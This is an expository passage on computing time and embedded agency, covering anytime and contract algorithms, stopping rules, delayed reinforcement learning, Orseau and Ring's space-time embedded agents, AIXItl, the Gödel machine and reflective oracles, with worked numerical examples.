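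The three procedures from the previous section illustrate this. They have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run. For a deadline of 1 second, the best program does nothing. For 2 or 4 seconds, it runs the first procedure, and for 8 seconds it runs the third. The universal program therefore runs the first procedure twice and then the third. On a machine four times faster, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. On the original machine, the optimal sequence for a random deadline has an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds and one of quality 0.5 after 7 seconds.

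The universal program on the fast machine is thus at least as good at every moment as the optimal sequence on the slow machine. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the universal program scores about 0.55 and the optimal sequence scores 0.25. Most of this gain comes from the hardware, since the third procedure alone would score about 0.58 on the fast machine.

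The universal program also has to stop at the right time. When a signal marks the deadline, it outputs its latest answer. If the time pressure is predictable, such as when an answer loses a fixed amount of value each second, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, which is the quality that the best program for this situation would reach. The universal program stops at the first answer that meets this level. Without a signal or an aspiration level, it generally can't stop at the right time.

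They also built a universal program for the mail sorter. At every arrival rate they tested, this program on a machine four times faster sorted more letters, and more accurately, than the optimal program on the original machine.

### A door that may lock at any moment

An interruptible algorithm alone is not enough if the door locks without warning, because nothing interrupts the agent. It finds out that its time is up only when its answer fails, so it has to decide for itself when to stop thinking.

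The usual rule is to stop thinking when the expected gain from more thought is smaller than the loss from the delay. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald called the gain minus the loss the value of computation. At the door, the loss from another tick is the risk that the lock closes before the agent answers.

Suppose the lock is equally likely to close at any time between tick 0 and tick 1,000. An agent that answers at tick *k*, for *k* up to 800, succeeds if its answer is right and the door is still open:

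$$V(k)=\left(0.2+\frac{k}{1000}\right)\left(1-\frac{k}{1000}\right)$$

This is highest at tick 400, where both factors are 0.6 and the chance of success is 0.36. The stopping rule gives the same result. If the door is still open at tick 400, another tick of thought adds 0.001 to the chance of a right answer. But the lock must close within the remaining 600 ticks, so there is a 1/600 chance that it closes during the next tick and the agent loses an answer that has a 0.6 chance of being right. The expected loss is 0.6/600, which is also 0.001. The gain is larger than the loss before tick 400 and smaller afterwards.

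A warning just before the lock closes would help a great deal. The table is based on the assumption that the agent can output its current answer as soon as the warning arrives.

| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No warning, answers at tick 400 | 0.36 |
| Warning, interruptible algorithm | 0.68 |
| Warning, contracts of 1, 2, 4, 8, … ticks | 0.37 |
| Warning, one contract of 500 ticks, with a guess if it is unfinished | 0.45 |

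The doubling schedule does worse than the single contract here because it protects against the worst possible deadline, while this designer knows how likely each deadline is. Zilberstein et al. also work out the best sequence of contracts for a known distribution of deadlines. Angelopoulos and Kamali note that this sequence is optimal only on average and has no worst-case guarantee.

The stopping rule can fail if the agent looks only one tick ahead. Suppose a method for the puzzle returns nothing for 300 ticks and then returns the correct answer. Running it for one tick gains nothing, so the agent would never start it. To avoid this, the agent has to compare stopping now with every later stopping time, which takes more computation.

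### The cost of deciding when to stop

Applying the rule takes time as well. If the agent checks whether to continue after every 10 ticks of thought, and each check takes 10 ticks, it spends half of its time checking. At the door with the random lock, its best stopping time is now tick 300, where its chance of success is only 0.245, compared with 0.2 for an immediate guess.

The agent could check less often, but if it calculates how often to check, that calculation also takes time, and it would need another rule to decide whether the calculation is worthwhile. This regress has no end as long as the agent has to justify every step of its deliberation.

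One solution is to make some level of the deliberation so fast that its running time hardly matters. Dean and Boddy leave scheduling time out of their analysis, arguing that their method is simple and the robot has few objects to consider at once. Another solution is to account for the time spent checking progress in the stopping rule, as *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (1996) does. The designer can also calculate the stopping time beforehand and install a program that always stops at tick 400.

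Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what the agent can learn from it. At the door, all puzzles have the same performance profile, so a check reveals nothing the designer didn't already know. If some puzzles were easy and the agent could tell after 100 ticks that its answer was certainly right, a check at that point could avoid 300 ticks of unnecessary risk.

### Testing fast and slow agents in the same half hour

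An evaluator faces a related problem when agents differ in speed. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo (2010) imagines a test in which students do exercises for half an hour and receive each new exercise as soon as they finish the last.

| Student | Exercises | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Second | 42 | 18 | 43% |
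| Third | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Fourth, answering at random | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

The fourth student has the most correct answers, and the third has the highest share of correct answers. Hernández-Orallo considers formulas that combine speed and accuracy, but if a score keeps rising with speed, an agent can always get the best result by guessing fast enough.

The same happens with a series of puzzle doors that never lock. In 30,000 ticks, a program that thinks for 800 ticks per door attempts 37 doors and opens all of them. One that thinks for 500 ticks per door attempts 60 and opens about 42. One that guesses after a single tick attempts 30,000 and opens about 6,000.

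The average reward per cycle removes the advantage of fast guessing but favors agents that stop while they are ahead. Suppose each random guess earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. An agent that keeps guessing averages zero in the long run, but one that stops at the best moments has an expected average of 0.58.

Hernández-Orallo therefore averages only the first *n*\* rewards:

$$n^*=\left\lfloor n\cdot\frac{t_n}{\tau}\right\rfloor$$

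Here *n* is the number of actions the agent has taken, *t*<sub>*n*</sub> is the time of the last one, τ is the length of the test, and the brackets mean rounding down. If an agent takes 10 actions in the first 5 minutes and then stops, only its first 5 actions count after 10 minutes, and only the first one after 30. He proved that a random agent acting at a constant rate can't keep a positive score by stopping, provided random behaviour earns zero on average in the environment. Agents may still gain by varying their speed, but he also proved that no way of doing so is best in every such environment.

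In this test, physical time determines how many cycles an agent completes, but each exercise still waits for the agent's answer. A slow agent therefore gets fewer opportunities, but none expires while it computes. Hernández-Orallo leaves continuously running environments to future work and points out that the evaluator would have to choose their speed, which may be too fast for some agents and too slow for others.

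### A decision problem that keeps moving

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually models the world as a Markov decision process, where the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In this model, as in AIXI's protocol, the environment does not change while the agent chooses an action.

*Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Anokin, Rishav and colleagues, 2025) changes this by adding a delay of *d* steps and a default policy. The agent's action takes effect in the first step, and the default policy then acts until the agent's next action is ready. The transition probabilities now connect states *d* steps apart, and the reward is the sum over all the steps in between. Depending on how the agent computes, its action may also be based on an observation many steps old.

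Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent choose the length of the delay. The environment advances at fixed intervals, called frames, whether or not the agent has finished. If the agent decides in state *s*<sub>*t*</sub> to compute for *k* frames, the value of its situation is

$$V(s_t)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\right]$$

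The sum contains the rewards that arrive while the agent computes, and *s*<sub>*t*+*k*</sub> is the state of the world when it has finished. The discount factor γ gives less weight to later rewards. In an ordinary decision process, *k* is always 1. A longer computation may lead to a better action, but the agent has to accept whatever happens in the meantime. The formula models computation as an event and has no separate penalty for thinking.

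### Delay as a fixed condition

Anokin and colleagues study delays caused by the agent's own neural network. If a network has three layers and each takes four steps of the environment's time, an action responds to an observation that is 12 steps old. The layers can work in parallel, with each layer starting on the next observation as soon as it has passed on its result. The network then produces an action every four steps, but each action is still based on an observation 12 steps old.

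They reduce this lag with skip connections, which let recent observations bypass some of the layers. The action then depends on an old observation that has passed through all the layers and on newer ones that have passed through fewer. The newest is only four steps old. The network also receives its own recent actions, because the older observations don't show how those actions have changed the world.

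How much this helps depends on how predictable the world is. If the most likely next state always occurs with probability 0.9, a prediction 4 steps ahead is right with probability 0.66, and one 12 steps ahead with probability 0.28. Anokin and colleagues derive lower bounds on the loss from delay that reflect this difference. A smaller lower bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so experiments are needed to show whether the loss falls.

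They trained agents on four simulated walking and running robots, with layers that each took one to four steps. On the Hopper robot, the agent with skip connections matched an ordinary agent with no delay, even when each layer took four steps. On two other robots, it did so when each layer took one or two steps. Among the several kinds of skip connection they compared, the best averaged 79% of the undelayed agent's score on the robots, 96% on simple grid worlds, and 52% on simplified Atari games.

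The fourth robot, HalfCheetah, still scored well below the undelayed agent. To find out why, Anokin and colleagues trained the delayed network to imitate an undelayed agent with a score of about 11,000. It reached 7,590, about the same as the 7,892 it had reached through its own learning. They conclude that the network, rather than the learning algorithm, limited the score.

Running layers in parallel made a 100-layer network 350% faster on a graphics processor, but a 10-layer network only 6% faster on an ordinary processor. In all these experiments, the delay is fixed, so the agent learns to act well despite it but can't shorten it when a situation is urgent.

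The Real-Time Reasoning Gym, the platform Wen and colleagues used for their experiments with language models, also fixes the time between updates. Its project page at the Stanford SALT Lab describes how agents in its three games use this time. A reactive agent must answer within a small budget at every update. A planning agent reasons as long as it needs and then carries out its plan step by step. AgileThinker, which combines the two, reserves the last part of each interval for a reactive model.

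For example, if the game advances every 4,096 tokens and the reserve is 1,000, the planner reasons for 3,096 tokens. The reactive model then reads the planner's unfinished reasoning and the latest observation and chooses an action, and the planner continues in the next interval. This makes a slow planner interruptible, since even a partial plan can improve the reactive model's decision. The designer sets the size of the reserve, so the delay is fixed here too.

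### Delay learned from experience

In *Learning to Wait*, She, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can learn how long something takes. A model started an operation on a simulated computer cluster and had to decide how long to wait before checking whether it had finished. Three operations took 35, 45 and 55 seconds on average, with random variation. After each attempt, the model received a short summary with the number of checks and the total time.

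The score, where lower is better, is

$$N\,e^{D/T}$$

A model that checks once, 7 seconds after a 35-second operation finishes, scores about 1.22. A model that checks too early and then again exactly when the operation finishes scores 2.

Over 12 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with long waits and gradually shortened them. GPT-5.1 waited about the right time from the start, presumably because it could already estimate how long such operations take. Qwen3-next always waited 60 seconds, which was long enough to avoid repeated checks. But on a 35-second operation, a 60-second wait scores about 2.04, slightly worse than checking twice without any delay.

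She and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt told the models to start with a cautious wait and then reduce it. This weakens the evidence that the models discovered the strategy themselves, though they still had to work out how far to reduce the wait for each operation.

The model learns the delay from experience, but the delay is mainly the duration of an outside process. The operation keeps running while the model writes its answer, and the writing time varied a great deal. She and colleagues don't subtract this time, so the model has to learn how much longer to wait after it has finished writing. It learns about its own computing time only as part of the total delay.

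### Delay as a choice

Muppidi and colleagues' agent decides how long to think. It has three parts:

- A planner searches through possible futures, in the style of the game program AlphaZero. It completes 32 simulations per frame.
- A reflex policy supplies an action for every frame while the planner works. It is the planner's own neural network without the search, and takes about two milliseconds.
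- A small network, called the gate, decides whether the next plan should take one, two, three or four frames.

If the gate chooses four frames, the reflex policy controls the first three, and the planned action takes effect in the fourth. The search includes the three reflex actions, so it plans for the situation the agent will be in by then. The gate's choice changes only the timing, not how much the planner computes per frame. Muppidi and colleagues first trained the planner, then kept it unchanged while training the gate on the game's rewards.

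They compared the gate with agents that always planned for the same number of frames, averaging each score over 100 games:

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Score with fixed time | Score with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |

In Pac-Man, the gate chose short plans when a ghost was close and long ones when the ghosts were far away. In Tetris, it reacted quickly on nearly empty boards and mostly planned for two or four frames on crowded ones. Danger shortened the planning time in Pac-Man and lengthened it in Tetris, so a rule such as "think longer in danger" would have failed in Pac-Man. The agent in Veness and colleagues' version of Pac-Man could not choose how long to plan.

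Muppidi and colleagues also tested the gate in Hex and Go with a chess clock. The board stays the same while the agent thinks, but the agent's time runs down, and when it runs out, the reflex policy plays the rest of the game. The gate can observe the remaining time. Its average score was 0.58 in Hex and 0.59 in Go, against 0.46 and 0.51 for the best fixed budget or rule of thumb. When little time was left, it mostly chose the shortest searches.

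The regress ends at the gate because the agent does not calculate whether choosing a planning time is worth the time it takes. The designers settled that question when they built the gate. Choosing takes a single pass through a small network, which requires far less computation than a search. The designers also selected the available planning times by hand, and the planner needs an exact simulator of the game.

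All this training used a simulation that advanced by exactly *k* frames for a plan of *k* frames. To test whether this was realistic, Muppidi and colleagues ran the game at 8 to 12 frames per second on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At 9 frames per second, the planner has 444 milliseconds to make a four-frame plan. The scores stayed close to those in the simulation without retraining.

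The slowest of the three processor types tested began to miss its deadlines at the highest frame rates. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate receives the state of the game and the planner's assessment of it, but no information about the processor's speed. If the processor overheated and slowed down, the gate could not directly detect that a plan that used to take four frames now takes five.

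## Agents that are computed by their environment

Muppidi and colleagues' gate can't directly detect an overheated processor, because the processor is not part of the game the agent plays. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring proposed a definition that puts the agent's computer into the modelled world. They start from their merger of bounded optimality with a universal prior and remove the separation between agent and environment, first by letting the environment rewrite the agent's code and then by letting it run that code.

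### The environment can rewrite the agent

In the merged definition, the agent's program outputs an action and the program that will run in the next cycle. Orseau and Ring then treat this next program as a proposal. The environment receives it together with the action and returns the program that will actually run. The two programs will often be identical, but an engineer may have installed better code, or a fire may have destroyed the computer.

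When the environment computes the agent, separate channels for actions and observations are unnecessary. The agent can write its actions into its own memory for the environment to read, and the environment can write observations there too. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, had already studied agents modelled on AIXI whose code the environment can read and write.

If environments can read the agent's code, then for every agent there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 forever and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can do as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. In the turn-based protocol, by contrast, the environment receives only actions, so it has to treat two programs with the same policy alike.

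Computation still takes no time at this step. Orseau and Ring assume that an infinitely powerful device runs the agent's code and returns the complete result immediately, so the code may even be uncomputable. In the door example, someone could replace the agent's program between two cycles, but a program that needs 800 ticks of computation would still return its answer before either lock closed.

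### The environment also runs the agent

The second step removes the device. The agent is now a collection of bits in the world, and the world's own laws determine what happens to them, including whether and how fast they run as a program. Orseau and Ring define the best agent as

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

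The terms have the following meanings:

- *π*<sub>1</sub> is the initial program, the bits that the programmers place in the world. Π<sup>*l*</sup> is the set of all programs of at most *l* bits.
- *π*<sub>*t*</sub> is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step *t*. The symbol *π*<sub><*t*</sub> stands for its contents at all earlier steps, and *π*<sub>1:*t*</sub> also includes step *t*.
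- *ρ* is the probability of the next contents, given the earlier ones.
- *u* is the utility of the history so far, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factors *γ*<sub>*t*</sub> add up to one.
- The last *V* is the value of everything that follows.

AIXI's formula contains a maximum for every future cycle because the agent chooses again each time. Orseau and Ring's definition contains a single maximum, over initial programs, and everything after that follows from *ρ*. They conclude that only the process that creates the initial program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice, though they add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

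A variation on the door example shows how the definition treats computing time. Suppose the door locks after 500 steps of the world, and the agent's computer normally performs one operation per step. After 100 operations, the computer overheats, and each further operation takes two steps. A program can prevent this by using its first 20 operations to switch on a fan.

A program that works on the puzzle from the start completes 300 operations, 100 in the first 100 steps and 200 in the remaining 400, and has a 0.5 chance of answering correctly. A program that switches on the fan first has 480 operations left for the puzzle and a 0.68 chance. If only opening the door has utility, the second program has the higher value. Under AIXItl's theory, the two programs would have equal value if their answers were equally good, because the environment would not change while they computed.

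The designer does not have to choose a time limit *t* here, because *ρ* determines how much computation the agent gets before the door locks. The length limit *l* is still needed, because a longer initial program can always store a reaction to one more situation, so without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret *l* as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to the initial program *π*<sub>1</sub>, and the agent may grow afterwards if the world has room for it.

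### A square of cells

Orseau and Ring illustrate their definition with a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells that all change at once according to their neighbours' states. The agent starts as a square of cells. With *l* = 10,000, for instance, the programmers can set the cells of a 100 × 100 square, and the surrounding cells may be in any state.

The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings to avoid the gliders.

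A glider in the Game of Life moves one cell diagonally every four updates. If it starts 50 diagonal cells from the heart, it arrives after about 200 updates. The agent computes through changes in its own cells during those same updates, so a defence that takes 250 updates to prepare comes too late, even though the rules contain no clock or time limit.

After the first few updates, it may be hard to tell which cells belong to the agent. The heart may drift out of the original square, or the agent's cells may mix with others. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating *π*<sub>*t*</sub> as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. The window may cover the entire grid, for example if the goal is to maximize the number of live cells. The definition lets us ask what it means for an agent to die, but it doesn't determine the agent's boundary.

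### What the definition leaves to its users

As in the merged definition, *ρ* should include everything we know about the world. Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about the universe to specify it, and this is the main gap in the definition. The knowledge matters more here than in AIXI's formula because *ρ* must also describe the machine that runs the agent, which AIXI's designer can take for granted. A universal prior without information about the hardware gives little reason to expect that the bits of *π*<sub>1</sub> will run as a program.

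The definition also evaluates the agent from outside. The programmers, or someone else, would have to find the best initial program, and with a universal prior no algorithm can do this in general. That program need not model anything. In the fan example, its first instruction can simply be to switch on the fan, with no representation of heat or of the lock.

Orseau and Ring see an advantage in this approach. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes the world by calculating, so a complete calculation would have to include itself. They avoid this problem by comparing the programs' values from outside. The best program then deals with self-reference only as far as doing so is useful in its world.

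Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of an agent inside its world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The fan example supports their doubt, because nearly all the work was in describing the computer, the fan and the lock, and the definition added only that the best program is the one with the highest average utility. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, because the agent's actions no longer appear explicitly.

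### What AIXItl and the Gödel machine can foresee

Orseau and Ring claim that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't, even in principle, predict changes to their own code or the effects of their actions on the devices that compute them. This claim is largely right about AIXItl but too strong for the Gödel machine.

Each of AIXItl's candidate programs estimates the reward it would obtain under the universal prior. The estimate assumes that the environment program receives the candidate's actions in every future cycle, whatever has happened before. An environment program may simulate a robot's whole body, and even a falling anvil crushing its computer, but the next action still comes from the undamaged candidate. AIXItl can predict that rewards will stop after the anvil falls, if its experience makes such an environment probable. But it can't predict that damage will make its later choices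 worse, or that a faster processor will make them better.

Rob Bensinger, in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that AIXItl could not foresee damage or upgrades even if it had detailed models of its hardware. A commenter on the post who discussed the matter with Hutter reports that Hutter expects no trouble in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and form a model of its body from what it sees. The commenter adds that this model may leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's actions. This is the part that matters for running time. A camera can show smoke coming from the processor, but in the turn-based protocol a slow processor has no consequences that the agent could learn about.

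The Gödel machine is different because its formal model lets the environment affect its memory. Schmidhuber's probabilistic axioms for error-prone hardware allow the machine to reason about damage to its own code.

For example, suppose an axiom states that each bit of memory flips with a probability of one in a billion per tick. Over a life of 10 billion ticks, a given bit in the proof searcher would flip about ten times, and the searcher might accept false proofs as a result. A rewrite could store three copies of this bit and restore the majority value every 1,000 ticks. The bit would then be lost only if two copies flipped within the same 1,000 ticks. The probability of this is about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup> for each interval, or 0.00003 over the machine's life. The machine can derive these figures and might prove that the rewrite is worthwhile, although the repair routine could fail too.

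Schmidhuber's machine that spends ten years building faster hardware is a second counterexample. It chooses its actions because of how it predicts they will change the device it later runs on. Orseau and Ring mention only a more limited possibility, a protocol through which outsiders propose new code with a proof that it is better.

The Gödel machine doesn't discover for itself that its hardware can make errors. Its designers have to supply axioms that allow for them. If the axioms describe perfect hardware and a bit flips anyway, the machine may read the altered memory and turn it into a theorem that contradicts the axioms, which makes its proofs worthless. Orseau and Ring's agent avoids this failure because it doesn't need proofs, but someone still has to include the error rate in *ρ*.

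### AIXItl as a robot among robots

In *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, Nate Soares of MIRI constructed two games in which AIXItl runs on a robot inside the world. The first takes place in a simulated world where robots store their programs in registers that other robots can inspect. Rob, the robot that runs AIXItl, carries cargo worth $1. Another robot, Omega, carries cargo worth $100. Omega inspects eight of Rob's registers and trades cargo only if they contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo in the next step.

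A short program written for this game can arrange its registers as Omega requires, but AIXItl can't, no matter how often it plays, because it controls only its output register. Soares concedes that for any agent one can construct a game that punishes it, but he argues that this game does not single out AIXItl and that a sufficiently rational agent should be able to win it.

The second game is more relevant to computing time. Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a lot of computation. If both cooperate, each receives 2. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob receives 3 and Omega receives 0. If Omega defects, each receives 1. Omega can measure Rob's temperature and defects if Rob heats up.

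Rob should cooperate without thinking hard. AIXItl runs its enormous collection of programs in every cycle, so it always heats up and receives 1, whatever it decides. Like MC-AIXI-CTW at the early-locking door, it can't learn to do better. It correctly learns from its percepts that Omega always defects, but it never finds out what would happen if it computed less. The delay is harmless here and only the heat matters, so shorter cycles would not help unless the environment also received information about the operations in each tick.

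In the comments on *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, several readers defend AIXItl. One points out that the program that wins the first game has an unfair advantage because its author knew the rules. An agent that could rewrite itself but didn't know the rules would probably replace itself with something useless before it learned them.

Another commenter proposes a way for AIXItl to rewrite the robot safely:

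1. The robot sends the contents of its registers to a "virtual" AIXItl as a percept.
2. AIXItl's output is a new program for the robot.
3. The robot stores a backup of its present state and runs the new program, which has no access to the backup.
4. The new program is in a language in which every program halts, and it ends with an instruction to restore the backup.

This arrangement leaves AIXItl unchanged, and AIXItl can learn which programs Omega rewards. The proposal therefore answers the claim that AIXItl can't change the registers. But its author acknowledges that AIXItl measures time in cycles, and any amount of time may pass while it thinks or the new program runs. The virtual AIXItl still doesn't represent its own death, and the environment might interfere with the backup. In the game with the thermometer, the virtual AIXItl would heat the robot as much as before.

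Soares accepts that AIXItl could do well if it sat outside the world and designed Rob's program, but he argues that any agent we build will be inside the world. He is clearly right on the narrower point that AIXItl's theorem doesn't cover such games, because the theorem compares claims in environments that respond only to actions.

### Playing against a copy

In 2003, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list that humans could meet a fair and physically possible challenge that AIXItl could not, with success measured only by reward. The challenge was to cooperate with a copy of oneself. Shane Legg had guessed that it would involve mathematical statements that refer to themselves. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would judge such statements better than humans, because it would learn from its rewards which answers count as correct.

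In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Yudkowsky argued that two copies of the same program will make the same choice, so they can only get 2 each or 1 each, and a rational program should cooperate. Wei Dai objected that game theorists do not generally accept this reasoning.

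AIXItl treats the copy as part of its environment. If the copy cooperates with a fixed probability *q*, cooperating is worth 2*q* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*q*. Defecting is always better by 1, so both copies defect and receive 1.

However, this doesn't establish that AIXItl can never cooperate with its copy. An environment program receives the agent's action before it returns a percept, so a very short program can report that the opponent made the same move as the agent. This program is never wrong, because two deterministic copies with matching percepts always make the same move. In the last round, cooperating is worth 1 more than defecting if the program is correct, and 1 less if the opponent's move is independent. An agent that plans with the universal prior should therefore cooperate in that round if the program has more than half the total weight. The program may not reach that weight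 if both copies have defected from the start, because a program in which the opponent always defects then fits the data equally well.

A candidate program inside AIXItl can predict the copy in this way without simulating it. Simulation would be impossible, since the copy may need 2<sup>*l*</sup> · *t* ticks per cycle and each candidate has only *t*.

### Why the agent is missing from its own hypotheses

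The copy illustrates a general difficulty. A universal agent has to consider every environment in a class, which usually takes more computation than computing any one of them. AIXI, for example, considers all computable environments but is not computable itself, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a perfect AIXI.

AIXItl is a special case. Its environment programs can have any length, and it is computable for fixed limits on its candidate policies' length and running time, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain it. However, the candidates don't have enough time to run those worlds. Some of the comments on Soares's article wrongly assume, as Katayama did, that AIXItl limits the length of its environment programs.

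Researchers at MIRI used reflective oracles to make the agent and its hypotheses equally powerful. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may call the same oracle. Given a program *M* and a probability *p*, it answers "yes" if *M* outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p* and "no" if the probability is less than *p*. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

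The random answers prevent the contradictions that usually arise when a program asks about itself. For example, an agent at the door may relax after a good forecast and hurry after a bad one. If it asks whether its probability of being in time is above 0.8, either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle says no with probability 0.8, the agent is in time with probability 0.8. Because this equals the threshold in the question, the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

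An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Suppose their expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. It describes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\big(V(\text{left})-V(\text{right})\big)$$

and asks whether this is greater than ½. If the answer is yes it goes left, and otherwise right. If the two actions are tied, either answer will do, so the ties that prevent an ordinary approximation of AIXI from settling cause no trouble. The agent is now a program that uses the oracle. If its environments are also programs that use the oracle, worlds that contain the agent, or others like it, can be among them.

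Wyeth and Hutter consider this version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. Some reflective oracle is limit computable, so the agent has a randomized anytime algorithm, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. They also see a serious limitation in the agent's unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

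If the programs are limited to a maximum length and a maximum number of steps, only finitely many questions to the oracle matter, so a computer can in principle find a consistent set of answers. Agents with the same limits can then reason about each other. But a question to the oracle still counts as a single step, no matter how much work the answer would otherwise require.

A limit of 500 steps therefore remains an external budget and does not have the effect of a door that locks at tick 500. Suppose solving the puzzle with certainty takes 800 steps, and the intermediate result after 400 steps fits into 30 bits. For each bit, the agent asks the oracle about a program that runs the first 400 steps and outputs that bit. If we ignore the steps needed to write the questions, the agent has the intermediate result after 30 steps and completes the remaining 400 steps by step 430, before the door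 locks. A real computer would have to find the oracle's answers first, and the theory does not count that time.

### Predicting one's own actions

Another approach lets the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Self-AIXI, from *Self-Predictive Universal AI* by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, does this with separate models of policy and environment. Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct version they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole history, as if a single program had produced both the actions and the percepts. This seems the obvious way to put AIXI into its environment, but researchers had generally assumed without proof that it would fail.

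Joint AIXI treats its actions as data, so when it considers an action, it gives more weight to the worlds in which that action was likely. Suppose it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above and considers two equally probable worlds. The agent and its opponent each independently cooperate with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

If the agent considers cooperating, the weight of the friendlier world rises to 0.9. The opponent then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and cooperating is worth 1.64. If the agent considers defecting, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.18, and defecting is worth 1.36. Joint AIXI therefore cooperates. AIXI does not treat its own action as evidence about the world, so for AIXI the opponent cooperates with probability 0.5 either way. Defecting is then worth 2 and cooperating is worth 1, so AIXI defects.

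Joint AIXI may fail to learn very simple environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider one that repeats the agent's last action as a percept. They prove that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's model assigns the correct percepts a probability that approaches zero as the sequence grows. AIXI's usual model avoids this problem because it includes the repeating environment with a fixed positive weight. The harmful sequence is uncomputable and chosen by an adversary, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would produce such actions itself.

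The failure depends on how the agent's model handles programs that never output another symbol. Because of these programs, the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than one. Rescaling them to add up to one at every step makes the model eventually predict every deterministic environment correctly, even with adversarial actions, as long as the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

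Wyeth and Hutter observe that an AI should be aware that the laws of physics govern its computations. But in joint AIXI, the history records only the results of these computations, not the time they took. Computing time would become part of the model if the history listed the contents of the agent's memory at every tick. The universal distribution would then play the role of Orseau and Ring's *ρ*, and the agent could no longer calculate outside the history it predicts.

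*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to groups of agents. An agent that is uncertain about its own future actions can learn about others that run similar algorithms by observing itself. This allows forms of cooperation that agents separate from their environment cannot achieve. The histories in this framework also consist of actions and percepts, so an agent can predict that it and its copy will both cooperate, but not that they will both take too long to act.

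*The World Is Bigger!*, from December 2025, comes closer to Orseau and Ring. It represents the agent as an automaton that a universal computer simulates as part of the environment. The world is always larger than the agent, so the agent always has more to learn. The paper therefore proposes a goal called interactivity, which measures how well an agent keeps adapting by learning new predictions. This goal doesn't directly reward meeting a deadline, so missing the door would lower the agent's score only if it left the agent with less to learn.
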